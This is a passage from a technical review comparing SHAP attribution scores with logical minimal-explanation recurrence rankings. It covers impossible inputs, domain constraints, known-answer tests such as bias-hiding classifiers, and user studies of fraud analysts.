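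SHAP has other weaknesses that matter even to someone who rejects relevance as a standard. One arises if the software treats class labels as quantities. Marques-Silva compares two decision trees with the same structure and the same minimal explanation, {x1}. They differ only in the numbers that label two classes, which are 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. The SHAP score for x1 is zero in the first tree and 0.278 in the second. This difference is meaningless if the numbers are only names for classes. Analysts can avoid the problem by explaining the probability or margin of the predicted class, as they normally do.

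Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections to Shapley values apply even to exact scores. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, as focusing on practical tools that approximate the values. But Kumar and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to divide an output into separate shares when the features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that are both zero on average. If only one is known, the expected output is still zero, so SHAP splits the output equally whatever the values are. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, so the scores add up correctly but don't show how the two inputs differ.

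*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing in the worst case at inferring how the model behaves around an instance. The proof applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the scores for each model.

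In a model with a single feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. Two such models with the same output at an instance and the same average output give the same score, even if one is flat around the instance and the other is steep. A loan applicant therefore can't learn from the score whether a slightly higher income would change the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and, where possible, querying the model directly.

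This criticism also applies to recurrence. With one feature, recurrence is 100% whenever some value of that feature would change the class, however far that value is from the applicant's own. SHAP and recurrence could therefore agree perfectly without either one answering the applicant's question.

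## When does low agreement show that the logical method is narrow?

A minimal explanation has to hold for every input in the feature space, including inputs that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the consequences with a small income model. The model predicts a high income for anyone who is married, a low income for any other man whose relationship status isn't "husband", and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man whose relationship status is "not in family", the only minimal explanation consists of marital status, relationship status and sex. Marital status is included because the model would predict a high income for a married man who is "not in family". If no such man exists, relationship status and sex are enough, and the recurrence of marital status drops from 100% to zero.

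Low agreement counts against the logical ranking when, as here, a feature has a high recurrence only because the method considers inputs that can't occur. Considering those inputs also makes explanations longer than necessary, as Yu and colleagues concede in their later paper on recurrence.

### Impossible inputs in both methods

The toy function x1 AND (x2 OR x3) shows how impossible inputs affect SHAP and recurrence. At (1,1,1), its minimal explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. If x1 and x2 are equal in all real data, only four inputs remain, and in each the output equals the shared value of x1 and x2. The minimal explanations are then {x1} and {x2}. The recurrence of x1 falls from 100% to 50%, and x2 stays at 50%. The recurrence of x3 falls from 50% to zero, because x3 affects the output only when x1 is on and x2 is off, which never happens in real data.

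For the SHAP scores, suppose x1 and x3 are independent and each is on half the time. With conditional SHAP, which uses only real inputs, the expected output starts at 1/2 and rises to 1 once x1 or x2 is known, so x1 and x2 score 1/4 each and x3 scores zero.

Interventional SHAP also draws on real background data, but it mixes the known values with values from other cases. When only x1 is known, it combines x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 from half of the background cases, and x3 then affects the output. The scores are 10/24 for x1 and 1/24 each for x2 and x3, and all the credit for x3 comes from inputs that can't occur.

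The table gives Kendall's tau-b between each version of SHAP and each version of recurrence.

| | Recurrence over all inputs | Recurrence over real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5 | 1 |

Agreement is perfect when both methods use the impossible inputs or neither does. It drops when only one uses them, and this counts against the logical method only when that method uses them and SHAP does not. The perfect score at the top left doesn't show that the explanations are sound, because both methods there credit x3 for impossible inputs.

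*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows that impossible inputs can also change SHAP's top feature. In one example, a model rejected a loan applicant aged 35. Age fully determines the life-stage column in the data, but KernelSHAP evaluated the model on combinations such as a 35-year-old whose life stage was "older". It ranked life stage first, with a score of +0.2299. When Lee and colleagues made life stage match age, its score fell to zero and age ranked first. They computed both sets of scores exactly, so sampling didn't cause the change.

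As with conditional SHAP, the second answer isn't better for every purpose. Lee and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. The logical method, as normally run, is true to the model.

### Linked features in the 5G data

Several features in the 5G-NIDD dataset can't vary independently. For example, *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* defines the hop count dHops as 255 minus dTtl, and TotBytes as the sum of SrcBytes and DstBytes. The study doesn't mention giving VoTE-XAI these rules. Without them, the tool has to consider flows in which one side sent more bytes than both sides together.

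The rule for dHops would change the study's most striking example, the 98.4% recurrence it reports for dTtl in slow-rate attacks. If dHops always equals 255 minus dTtl, fixing either feature fixes the other. No minimal explanation would then contain both, and every explanation with dTtl would have a counterpart with dHops in its place. The two features would therefore have the same recurrence, which could not exceed 50%, so dTtl would fall below the 80% threshold for the study's chart.

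dTtl may still be important. Nearly every explanation might contain the information in the two columns, through one column or the other. Merging the columns before counting would avoid splitting the count between them.

The effect on TotBytes, which appears in 91.6% of the explanations for SYN scans, could be in either direction. Any two of the three byte counts determine the third, so SrcBytes and DstBytes could together replace TotBytes in some explanations. But a small total limits both parts, so fixing TotBytes would rule out more inputs than before, which could make it more useful.

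### Ways to narrow the guarantee

There are several ways to make the logical method ignore some inputs. The table applies four of them to the toy function at (1,1,1).

| What the guarantee covers | Minimal explanations | Recurrence of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| All matching inputs | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} | 100%, 50%, 50% |
| Matching inputs where x1 = x2 | {x1}, {x2} | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| At least 75% of matching inputs | {x1} | 100%, 0%, 0% |
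| Matching inputs with at most one feature changed | {x1} | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Matching inputs in a sample of (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Each row is correct for its own guarantee, so a recurrence figure means little unless the researchers state which inputs they checked.

### Domain constraints

A domain constraint is a rule about which inputs are possible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, ignore how the classifier labels impossible inputs. They prove that every explanation found without the constraint contains one that is valid with it. A set of features that is sufficient across all inputs is still sufficient across the possible ones, and we can then drop any features it no longer needs. Adding a constraint therefore never makes the shortest explanation longer.

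Giving impossible inputs the opposite class lengthens explanations instead, because an explanation then has to rule out all of them. Gorji and Rubin compare the options for a patient in a dataset on head injuries, where each category of age, eye response and so on has its own yes-or-no column. Ignoring the constraint gives an explanation with four conditions, and treating impossible inputs as irrelevant gives one with three. Giving them the opposite class gives a single explanation that lists every category of all five variables.

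Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. For one tic-tac-toe board where X has won, Gorji and Rubin found 8 minimal explanations without constraints, 11 after ruling out boards with an X and an O in the same square, and 46 after allowing only boards that legal play can produce. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and an O in a fourth, and no square from X's winning row. The rules of the game make it valid, but it reveals little about how the classifier recognises a win.

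Cooper and Amgoud show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* how badly dependencies between features can distort a count of minimal explanations. In their example, a model has 21 yes-or-no features but uses only the last one, which in real data is on exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are on. If all 21 are on, the last feature is a minimal explanation by itself, but so is any group of ten others, which makes 184,757 explanations in total. The last feature appears in only one of them, so its recurrence is about 0.0005%, while each of the 20 features that the model ignores has a recurrence of about 50%.

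Cooper and Amgoud solve this by discarding an explanation if another covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example, only the last feature remains. But their test can't distinguish {x1} from {x2} in the toy function, because both cover the same inputs. Their strictest version keeps just one of the two, chosen arbitrarily, so x1's recurrence would be 100% or zero depending on that choice.

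These examples assume someone knows the constraints. In their 2022 experiments, Yu and colleagues instead mined if-then rules from training data, such as "if the relationship status is husband, the person is married". The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees before and after they applied the rules. The last column repeats the tau between SHAP and recurrence from their later study, for which they trained separate models on the same datasets.

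| Dataset | Sufficient: before | After | Contrastive: before | After | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 | 0.12 |
| compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 | −0.10 |
| lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 | −0.39 |

Sufficient explanations became up to 43% shorter. Contrastive explanations became longer because changing one feature alone often produces a person who could not exist, so a realistic change has to alter other features too.

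Lending has by far the lowest tau in the table, yet the rules hardly shorten its sufficient explanations. If impossible inputs were the main cause of low agreement, tau should be lowest where the rules shorten explanations most, but the pattern is nearly the opposite. Four datasets are too few to be conclusive, though, and a change in explanation length doesn't show how the feature ranking changed.

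Another of their results better supports the charge of narrowness. Yu and colleagues tested whether all the features whose SHAP scores supported a prediction were together sufficient for it. For boosted trees, they were sufficient in 72.9% of cases over the whole feature space and in 93.8% once the rules excluded some inputs. About three quarters of SHAP's failures therefore depended on inputs that broke a rule. For decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 91.7%. This test is easier to pass than matching a ranking, since most of the successful sets contained many more features than necessary.

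An explanation that uses a domain constraint guarantees nothing about an input that breaks that constraint. This risk is small for rules that hold by definition, but mined rules are only certain to hold for the data they came from. The mined rules in the experiment were on average about 99% accurate on new data, but with nearly 2,000 of them per dataset, a new case could still break several. Yu and colleagues provide a way to find the rules that each explanation relies on, so that a user can judge whether to trust them.

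### Probabilistic explanations

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) still considers every input, but accepts a set of features if a chosen share of the matching points in feature space, such as 95%, get the same class, rather than all of them. With random forests, this cut the average explanation from 21.5 features to 2.9 on a dataset of radar signals, from 5.6 to 3.2 on the adult dataset, and from 2.2 to 1.7 on the lending dataset. For neural networks that tell a handwritten 0 from an 8, a 99% requirement cut the average from 28.8 pixels to 10.1.

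In the same experiments, every feature belonged to at least one minimal explanation in five of the 17 random forest datasets, including a credit dataset with 21 features. So when the guarantee covers every possible input, learning that a feature is relevant can tell an analyst almost nothing about the prediction.

A 95% guarantee allows exceptions, and the 95% is measured over feature space rather than real cases, so impossible inputs still count. In the toy function with x1 always equal to x2, {x1} is right for every real input but for only 75% of matching points, so a 95% requirement would reject it. The requirement could also accept a poor explanation, because the 5% of points with a different class might include most of the cases that occur in practice.

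Adding a feature can also make a sufficient set insufficient. For x1 OR x2 at (1,0), 75% of all points get the predicted class, but only 50% of those with x2 = 0 do. Izza and colleagues therefore look for sufficient sets that become insufficient if we drop any one feature, although dropping several at once might still leave a sufficient set. The effect of adding features also makes recurrence harder to compute, because MARCO relies on sufficient sets staying sufficient when features are added.

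### Limits on distance and samples

Another option is to check only inputs close to the instance. If distance is the number of features that differ, and the limit is one, only x1 can flip the toy function's prediction at (1,1,1), so {x1} is the only explanation. With a limit of two, the input (1,0,0) is also checked, and the explanations are the same as for the whole feature space. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond the limit, so the user has to choose a limit that is large enough. For numerical features, the user also has to decide how to compare differences in different units, such as how many bytes count as much as one network hop.

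Nearby inputs can also be impossible. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the input (0,1,1), which makes x1 necessary, never occurs, even though it differs from the instance in only one feature.

A sample that contains only real cases avoids impossible inputs. Checking explanations against a sample is also fast, even for a model whose inner workings are secret. The tool nuSHAP uses samples this way. But the explanations hold only for the sample, and Cooper and Amgoud show that they can contradict one another. Suppose a classifier's explanation for labelling a mouse a mammal is that it feeds its young milk, and its explanation for labelling an eagle a non-mammal is that it lays eggs. Both explanations pass the check if the sample has no platypus. But a platypus does both, so the two explanations together imply that it is both a mammal and a non-mammal.

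One of their small examples has the same flaw. The classifier returns 1 if f1 and f2 are both on or if f3 and f4 are both on. In a sample of six inputs, f1 is never on without f2, so "f1 is on" counts as sufficient for class 1. Every sampled input with f4 off has class 0, so "f4 is off" counts as sufficient for class 0. An input with f1 on and f4 off matches both explanations, a contradiction that can't arise when sufficiency is checked over the full feature space.

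### Effect sizes and true causes

Excluding impossible inputs doesn't help an analyst who wants to know how strongly each feature affected the output. Suppose an alert fires when a computer's failed logins and probed ports add up to at least 5, and each count averages 1 in the background data. A computer with 500 failed logins and 6 probed ports triggers the alert, and either count alone would be enough. Both features have a recurrence of 50%, but their SHAP scores on the sum are 499 and 5. Size-weighted recurrence also ties them, because each explanation contains one feature. If the analyst wants to know which behaviour was more unusual, the mismatch shows a limit of the logical method.

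Another limit of both SHAP and minimal explanations is that they describe the model, not the attack. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* argues that, since no model is perfect, VoTE-XAI's features for a correctly detected attack are as accurate as possible. But even a perfectly accurate model can have explanations that don't fit the attack. For example, two detectors could classify every test flow correctly, one using only the rate of connection requests and the other using only sTtl. The second could do this if all the attacking machines in the test network happened to be the same number of hops away. For the same flood, the minimal explanation would be the request rate for the first detector and sTtl for the second. Both explanations would be sound, but only the request rate is related to how a flood works.

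Domain constraints can hide this difference. If high request rates and that sTtl value always occur together in the recorded data, a rule mined from the data can make the request rate a sufficient explanation for the second detector too, even though that detector does not use the request rate. An analyst would probably find that explanation more convincing, but it would hide the fact that an attacker could evade the detector by changing the time-to-live.

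### When rare inputs matter

Some inputs that seem irrelevant are rare but possible. In the compas example, recurrence ranked "Asian" first and SHAP gave it little weight. A correct domain constraint would not remove Asian defendants, because they exist. Someone checking the model for discrimination needs to know if it treats them differently, even though they are few.

Rare inputs matter even more when someone has a reason to produce them. Létoffé and colleagues point out that every contrastive explanation corresponds to an adversarial example. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so an input's rarity in the training data offers little protection.

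This also affects how we should read the contrastive explanations that grew when Yu and colleagues applied their rules. On the lending data, flipping a prediction took a change to one feature without the rules and about two with them. The explanations found with the rules are more useful to an honest applicant who wants a realistic way to get a different decision. A lender worried about fraud is better served by those found without the rules, since a dishonest applicant can enter a combination of answers that no honest person would give.

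Even an attacker can't produce some combinations of feature values. Monitoring software calculates TotBytes by adding its two parts, so no traffic can make the total smaller than either part. Checking such inputs makes explanations longer without making the detector any safer. However, an attacker may be able to break a pattern found in past traffic.

The meaning of x3's 50% recurrence in the toy function depends on the same distinction. If x1 and x2 are equal by definition, the 50% comes from inputs that can't exist, and SHAP is right to give x3 no credit. If they are two behaviours that have always occurred together so far, the 50% is a useful warning, because an attacker who keeps x1 on but turns x2 off would trigger the alert only if x3 is on.

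## What evidence could tell the readings apart?

Comparing two rankings cannot establish whether an attacker can turn x2 off while keeping x1 on, because that is a fact about networks. An agreement score measures only how close the rankings are to each other, so it cannot show how accurate either one is.

Two methods can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose a bank's model decides real applications by gender but decides any unlikely combination of answers by loan size. Two tools that test the model mostly on made-up applicants with such combinations will both rank loan size first, even for real applicants whose loan size made no difference. Low agreement shows that at least one method is wrong only if both are meant to measure the same thing.

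Krishna and colleagues point out that the true importance of features is usually unknown for the models people most want to explain. The evidence therefore has to come from outside the agreement score. Researchers can re-run a comparison with matched settings, build models whose workings they know, change the inputs, or watch people use the explanations.

### Matched re-runs

The easiest way to get evidence would be to repeat a comparison after removing the differences between the methods. For the 5G study, a researcher could start with the published code and the same 268 alerts, remove the differences one at a time, and measure the agreement for each alert after each change.

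| Change | If agreement rises | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP explains the decision, not the margin | The methods were explaining different outputs | The choice of output is not the main cause |
| Both methods use only inputs that can occur | Impossible inputs caused part of the divergence | The charge that the logical method is narrow loses force |
| The program lists every minimal explanation | The partial counts were biased | The partial counts were good enough |
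| Corrected SHAP scores replace recurrence | Counting only minimal sets caused part of it | SHAP differs from sufficiency however one counts |

For the second change, the researcher should also record how much each ranking differs from its own earlier version. If the logical ranking changed a lot and the SHAP ranking hardly changed, the logical ranking was the one that depended on impossible inputs.

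Lee and colleagues measured how much this change affects SHAP on nine datasets with four kinds of model. Before the change, between 64% and 74% of the feature combinations that SHAP evaluated broke at least one rule about which values go together. Enforcing these rules gave an average Jaccard distance of 0.45 between the old and new top-three lists. Two lists that share two of their three features have a distance of 0.50, so the average effect was close to replacing one feature. Re-running the comparison with these rules enforced could therefore change the SHAP rankings substantially.

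Full enumeration is also feasible. It takes about 17 hours for each of the ten attack classes in the phone-signalling dataset, or roughly a week in total, on the researchers' laptop processor. Computing SHAP on the decision is harder because, with so many features, the scores have to be estimated. Running the estimate twice with different random samples would show how much disagreement comes from noise.

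Testing one change at a time can miss a cause. One example is a detector based on the toy function x1 AND (x2 OR x3). Its margin is 1 for an alert, −1 if only x1 is missing, and −9 if x2 and x3 are both off. When all three inputs are on, recurrence ranks x1 first and ties the others. In the background data, the inputs are independent, with x1 on 90% of the time and the other two each on half the time. The table gives the SHAP scores with that background and with one that makes all inputs equally likely.

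| Output and background | x1 | x2 and x3, each | Tau-b with recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, actual background | 0.18 | 1.23 | −1 |
| Margin, all inputs equally likely | 0.92 | 1.17 | −1 |
| Decision, actual background | 0.09 | 0.12 | −1 |
| Decision, all inputs equally likely | 0.46 | 0.08 | 1 |

Made alone, neither change affects tau-b, but making both turns complete disagreement into perfect agreement. A researcher who tried them only separately would wrongly rule out both. With four changes, trying every combination takes 16 runs.

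Re-running SHAP with a different setting can reveal the cause of a mismatch, but not which setting was right. If agreement rises when SHAP explains the decision instead of the margin, the original scores were still correct for the margin. The researcher then has to find out which of the two the analysts wanted to understand.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also build a model, so that they know which features it uses, and then check which method finds them. Biradar and colleagues did this with classifiers that hide a bias, following a design by Slack and colleagues. The classifier first checks whether an input looks like a real case. If it does, a second model uses only a sensitive feature, such as race. Otherwise, the decision depends on harmless features. SHAP and LIME test a classifier on many artificial inputs, so their scores partly describe the harmless behaviour.

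One test used records of 6,172 defendants from the Compas data, with two made-up features as the harmless ones. Biradar and colleagues listed all the minimal explanations for each test case and ranked the features by three logical indices. In the experiment designed to fool SHAP, they obtained these results:

| Method | Race ranked first | Race in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 41.6% | 79.5% |
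| Holler-Packel (same order as recurrence) | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| Deegan-Packel | 86.7% | 96.3% |
| Responsibility | 94.6% | 100% |

Biradar and colleagues explain that the remaining cases were real defendants whom the first stage had mistaken for artificial inputs, so race didn't decide their predictions. These cases are therefore not simply failures of the logical indices. SHAP's result is still far below what a correct ranking would achieve, but an auditor who read its top three features would have found race in about four cases out of five.

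Responsibility's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers allowed ties. Responsibility also ranked the first made-up feature top in 60.8% of cases, so that feature must have tied with race in at least 55% of them.

In a second test, on German credit data, the classifiers hid a gender bias. The logical indices ranked gender first in at least 87% of cases, while SHAP and LIME never did and usually ranked the loan rate first. Each tool was tested on a classifier designed to fool it, so the test did not directly measure whether SHAP and LIME agree, but it shows how they could agree on the wrong feature.

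The design of these experiments strongly favours the logical indices. If changing only a defendant's race leaves a record that the first stage still accepts as real, the prediction flips. Race must then be in every minimal explanation, and no feature can have a higher recurrence. The known answer is therefore almost the same as the definition of 100% recurrence. The classifiers also exploit a specific weakness in SHAP, so the results are more relevant to an auditor who suspects deception than to an analyst with an ordinary detector.

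A different known answer can favour SHAP. If a researcher built the alert rule with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and treated the order of the weights as the correct ranking, SHAP would match it but recurrence would not.

Lee and colleagues built a loan model on which recurrence would also work poorly. The model outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else, plus a penalty when an applicant's age and life stage contradict each other. No real applicant triggers the penalty, so age should rank first. KernelSHAP used contradictory pairs in 31.8% of its feature combinations, and it ranked life stage first more often as the penalty grew. SHAP always ranked age first when it was restricted to valid pairs.

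They didn't test recurrence, but we can work out how it would rank the features. Over all inputs, changing either feature of a middle-aged applicant of 35 can trigger the penalty, so the only minimal explanation contains both features and they tie. With valid inputs only, age alone is enough to guarantee the output, and recurrence gives the right answer for this applicant. For a young applicant, though, life stage alone also guarantees the output if everyone in that stage is under 50, so the features tie again.

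Another known-answer test uses parts of a model that can't affect its output. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses over time, to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Connections in these networks can have zero weight, and a pixel cannot influence the result if all its connections to the next layer do. Kar and colleagues prove that a minimal sufficient explanation never contains such a pixel. They counted a pixel as relevant under SHAP if its score was further from zero than a fixed threshold.

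| Samples used by SHAP | Disconnected pixels among those marked relevant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 173.6 seconds |

The average error rate is 47%, which is serious for anyone who uses SHAP in this way. But the exact interventional SHAP score for a disconnected pixel is zero, so the errors must come from estimation. The drop in the error rate with larger samples is consistent with this. The errors therefore don't support the claim that exact SHAP scores mislead, and they don't apply to the 5G study, whose SHAP scores didn't depend on this kind of sampling.

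The 47% also needs a baseline. If half the pixels were disconnected, marking pixels at random would produce about 50%. The test also favours the logical method, because it counts only the useless pixels that a method includes, not the important ones it leaves out. A method that picked one connected pixel at random would therefore get a perfect score.

A more balanced experiment would use several models that differ in what makes a feature important. One might contain a hidden shortcut, another might have a group of features that can substitute for one another, and a third might have two features of very different strength. Researchers would have to state the question for each model before running either method, since the question determines which ranking counts as correct.

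### Changing one feature

For a model already in use, changing its inputs is a more direct test. If a feature is in every minimal explanation of an alert, changing that feature alone to at least one other value must stop the alert. In the 5G study, the time-to-live of packets from the sender (sTtl) appeared in every explanation for seven of the eight attack classes in 5G-NIDD. The mean size of the sender's packets appeared in every explanation for the three kinds of scan and for UDP floods.

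Anyone with the detector can find which values of a feature stop an alert. A tree ensemble's output changes only where some tree has a split, so the feature's possible values fall into a limited number of intervals. Testing one value from each interval covers every possible value, and each test takes one run of the detector.

This would also resolve a doubt about the phone-signalling dataset, where the program spent only an hour listing explanations. If changing a feature's value never stops the alert, at least one minimal explanation must lack that feature, so a reported share of 100% is too high. The researcher can check this without running the 17-hour enumeration.

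The next step is to check whether a value that stops the alert could occur in real traffic. Time-to-live is an eight-bit number, so it cannot exceed 255. If only higher values stop the alert, the feature is in every explanation only because of impossible inputs, and the logical method is too narrow. If an ordinary value stops it, the attacker may have a way to avoid detection, and the analyst could not tell this from a SHAP score near zero.

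That wouldn't mean SHAP had computed the score wrongly. Sarpong and Commey warn that people often confuse an attribution with a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. A low score would mislead only an analyst who took it to mean that changing the feature wouldn't affect the prediction.

Sending altered traffic through the network and recording it again is a more convincing test than editing a recorded number. An attacker who pads scan packets changes their mean size, but also the byte counts and perhaps the timing, and those other changes could keep the alert on even if editing the mean size in the record would have turned it off. Seq needs a different test because it is the recording program's own sequence number. If the same attack raised an alert early in a recording but not later, this would be strong evidence that the detector had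 learned an artefact.

Changing one feature at a time can't test substitutes, or any other feature that is missing from at least one minimal explanation. To test these, the researcher has to change all the features in a contrastive set together. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes distance-limited versions of these sets, which would help the researcher find small changes first.

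### Removing the top features

A common way to compare explanation methods is to remove the features each ranks highest and see which removal affects the model more. Gaspar and colleagues, whose work the 5G study reviews, removed or replaced features that SHAP and LIME ranked as important in neural-network intrusion detectors and recorded how the classifications changed.

The result depends on what replaces the removed values. In the earlier ping example, an alert needs "not a ping" and either of two warning signs. Nearly all background flows meet the first condition, and few show either sign. The table shows how often the alert remains after a removal, first with replacement values drawn from the background data and then with any values allowed.

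| Removed features | Survives with background values | Survives with any values |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a ping" (recurrence's top feature) | 99% | no |
| One warning sign (SHAP's joint top feature) | 100% | yes |
| "Not a ping" and one sign (recurrence's top two) | 99% | no |
| Both signs (SHAP's top two) | 2% | no |

SHAP easily outperforms recurrence when the researcher removes two features and fills in background values, but recurrence does better when the researcher removes one feature and allows any replacement. Neither removal test is a neutral comparison, because each repeats the definition of one of the methods.

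Filling in values can also create impossible inputs, which are part of the dispute. Remove and retrain avoids them by deleting the features and training a new model, but it no longer tests the original model. In the 5G data, for example, if the researcher deleted dTtl, a new detector could get the same information from dHops. It would then be nearly as accurate as the original, even if the original had relied on dTtl for every alert. Krishna and colleagues add that many people who need explanations don't have the access to the model that this test requires.

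### How people use explanations

The claim that SHAP misleads analysts is about their decisions. Three studies have measured whether SHAP improves the decisions of people who review a model's warnings. In the table, the comparison group saw the case and the model's score but no explanation.

| Study | Reviewers | Accuracy with the score only | Accuracy with SHAP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | 102 students | 59% | 61% |
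| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | 51.0% | 59.7% |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | the same 3 analysts | 82.2% | 81.9% |

None of the differences is statistically significant.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked students on a machine-learning course to judge whether a model was right to predict a high income. The students judged ten cases without SHAP and then the same ten with it. SHAP probably changed their accuracy by less than five percentage points in either direction, and it didn't reduce the mental effort they reported.

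In a second experiment with 57 people, mostly graduate students, the model predicted whether school pupils would pass mathematics. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did change what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without an explanation mentioned absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw a large SHAP score for absences. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which people shown SHAP scores overlooked a feature that people without them had considered. This is evidence against the worry that low SHAP scores make analysts overlook features, but people in the experiment could see all 13 of a pupil's features, and an analyst with 92 may never look beyond the top of the list.

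In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) had professional fraud analysts review real card payments that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with no help, 200 with the model's score, and 300 with the score and a SHAP explanation. They were most accurate with no help, at 62.0%, but also slowest, taking about 60 seconds per payment compared with 45 in each of the other two conditions. Adding SHAP seemed to recover most of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

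Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. Fraud made up 15% of the payments instead of half, and the analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments. Two conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

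| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per payment | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 38.4% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 29.9% |

SHAP made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone and brought no measurable benefit. They rated the information in the fake explanations as much worse, but this made little difference to their decisions. If random features do about as well as SHAP's, an imperfect ranking may do little harm, because analysts hardly rely on it. A better ranking might not help much either, which is a problem for anyone who expects logical explanations to improve decisions.

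This doesn't rule out harm. The analysts caught fewer frauds with SHAP than with the score alone, and a real fall from 49% to 38% would be serious. But 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, too few to separate such a fall from chance. The fall was as large with random features, so if it was real, it probably came from showing an explanation at all rather than from SHAP's choice of features. The order of the experiment also complicates the comparison, because the analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and the fake ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

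People's opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for these measurements. In the same study, analysts rated the information as high quality for 64% of payments with SHAP and 54% with the score alone, although SHAP didn't improve their decisions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that useful explanations improved people's performance, but placebo explanations would have seemed just as good in a survey alone. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a test of image explanations in which 43 participants identified slightly more objects with Grad-CAM, an older method, but chose it as the best explanation in only 15% of trials, against 60% for MorphoSHAP. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under European data-protection law, two participants called SHAP's explanations potentially misleading, but this doesn't show that the explanations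 led anyone to make a worse decision.

### Do people do better with logical explanations?

None of these decision studies gave analysts minimal sufficient explanations. The closest evidence comes from Anchors, a tool that looks for a short rule under which the prediction nearly always stays the same. Such a rule resembles a sufficient explanation, but Anchors finds it by sampling and can't guarantee that it is sufficient. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues in which people predicted a model's decisions more accurately after seeing several such rules than after seeing additive scores.

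A later comparison doesn't confirm that advantage. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) asked people to predict a detector's output before and after seeing explanations. SHAP helped slightly more than Anchors, but neither improvement was significant. With LIME, people did 13% worse than before, yet they rated it the most useful of the three.

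Predicting a model's output is also not an analyst's job. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which success at this task didn't indicate how well explanations helped people with a real task.

The same SHAP scores could help one analyst and mislead another, depending on how each reasons with them. *CoAX* (2026) used a computer model of human reasoning to infer the strategies behind people's answers. Among people who trained with attribution scores and then worked without them, those who added up the contributions did better than those who sorted cases by a few sensitive features. On wine-quality data, strategies that relied on the most prominent features did poorly, perhaps because the linear explanations were misleading.

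Showing analysts both rankings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. These conflicts were between statistical methods, but an analyst who doesn't know what SHAP and recurrence each measure would probably find a conflict between them no easier to resolve.

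A study that could separate the readings would use alerts on which SHAP and the logical method clearly disagree. One group of analysts would see only the detector's score, and the others would also see SHAP's top features, the features with the highest recurrence, or random features. All groups would do two tasks:

- Name a change to the traffic that would stop the alert, which the researchers can check by running the detector.
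- Say how the flow differs from normal traffic, which they can check against recorded data.

If SHAP is misleading, the SHAP group should do worse than the score-only group on at least one task. If the logical method is too narrow, the group with the recurrence ranking should propose changes that could not occur in real traffic. If the methods address different questions, the recurrence group should do better on the first task and the SHAP group on the second.

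If analysts are right about 60% of the time, such a study would need roughly 1,500 independent decisions per group to detect a difference of five percentage points, three times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues collected.
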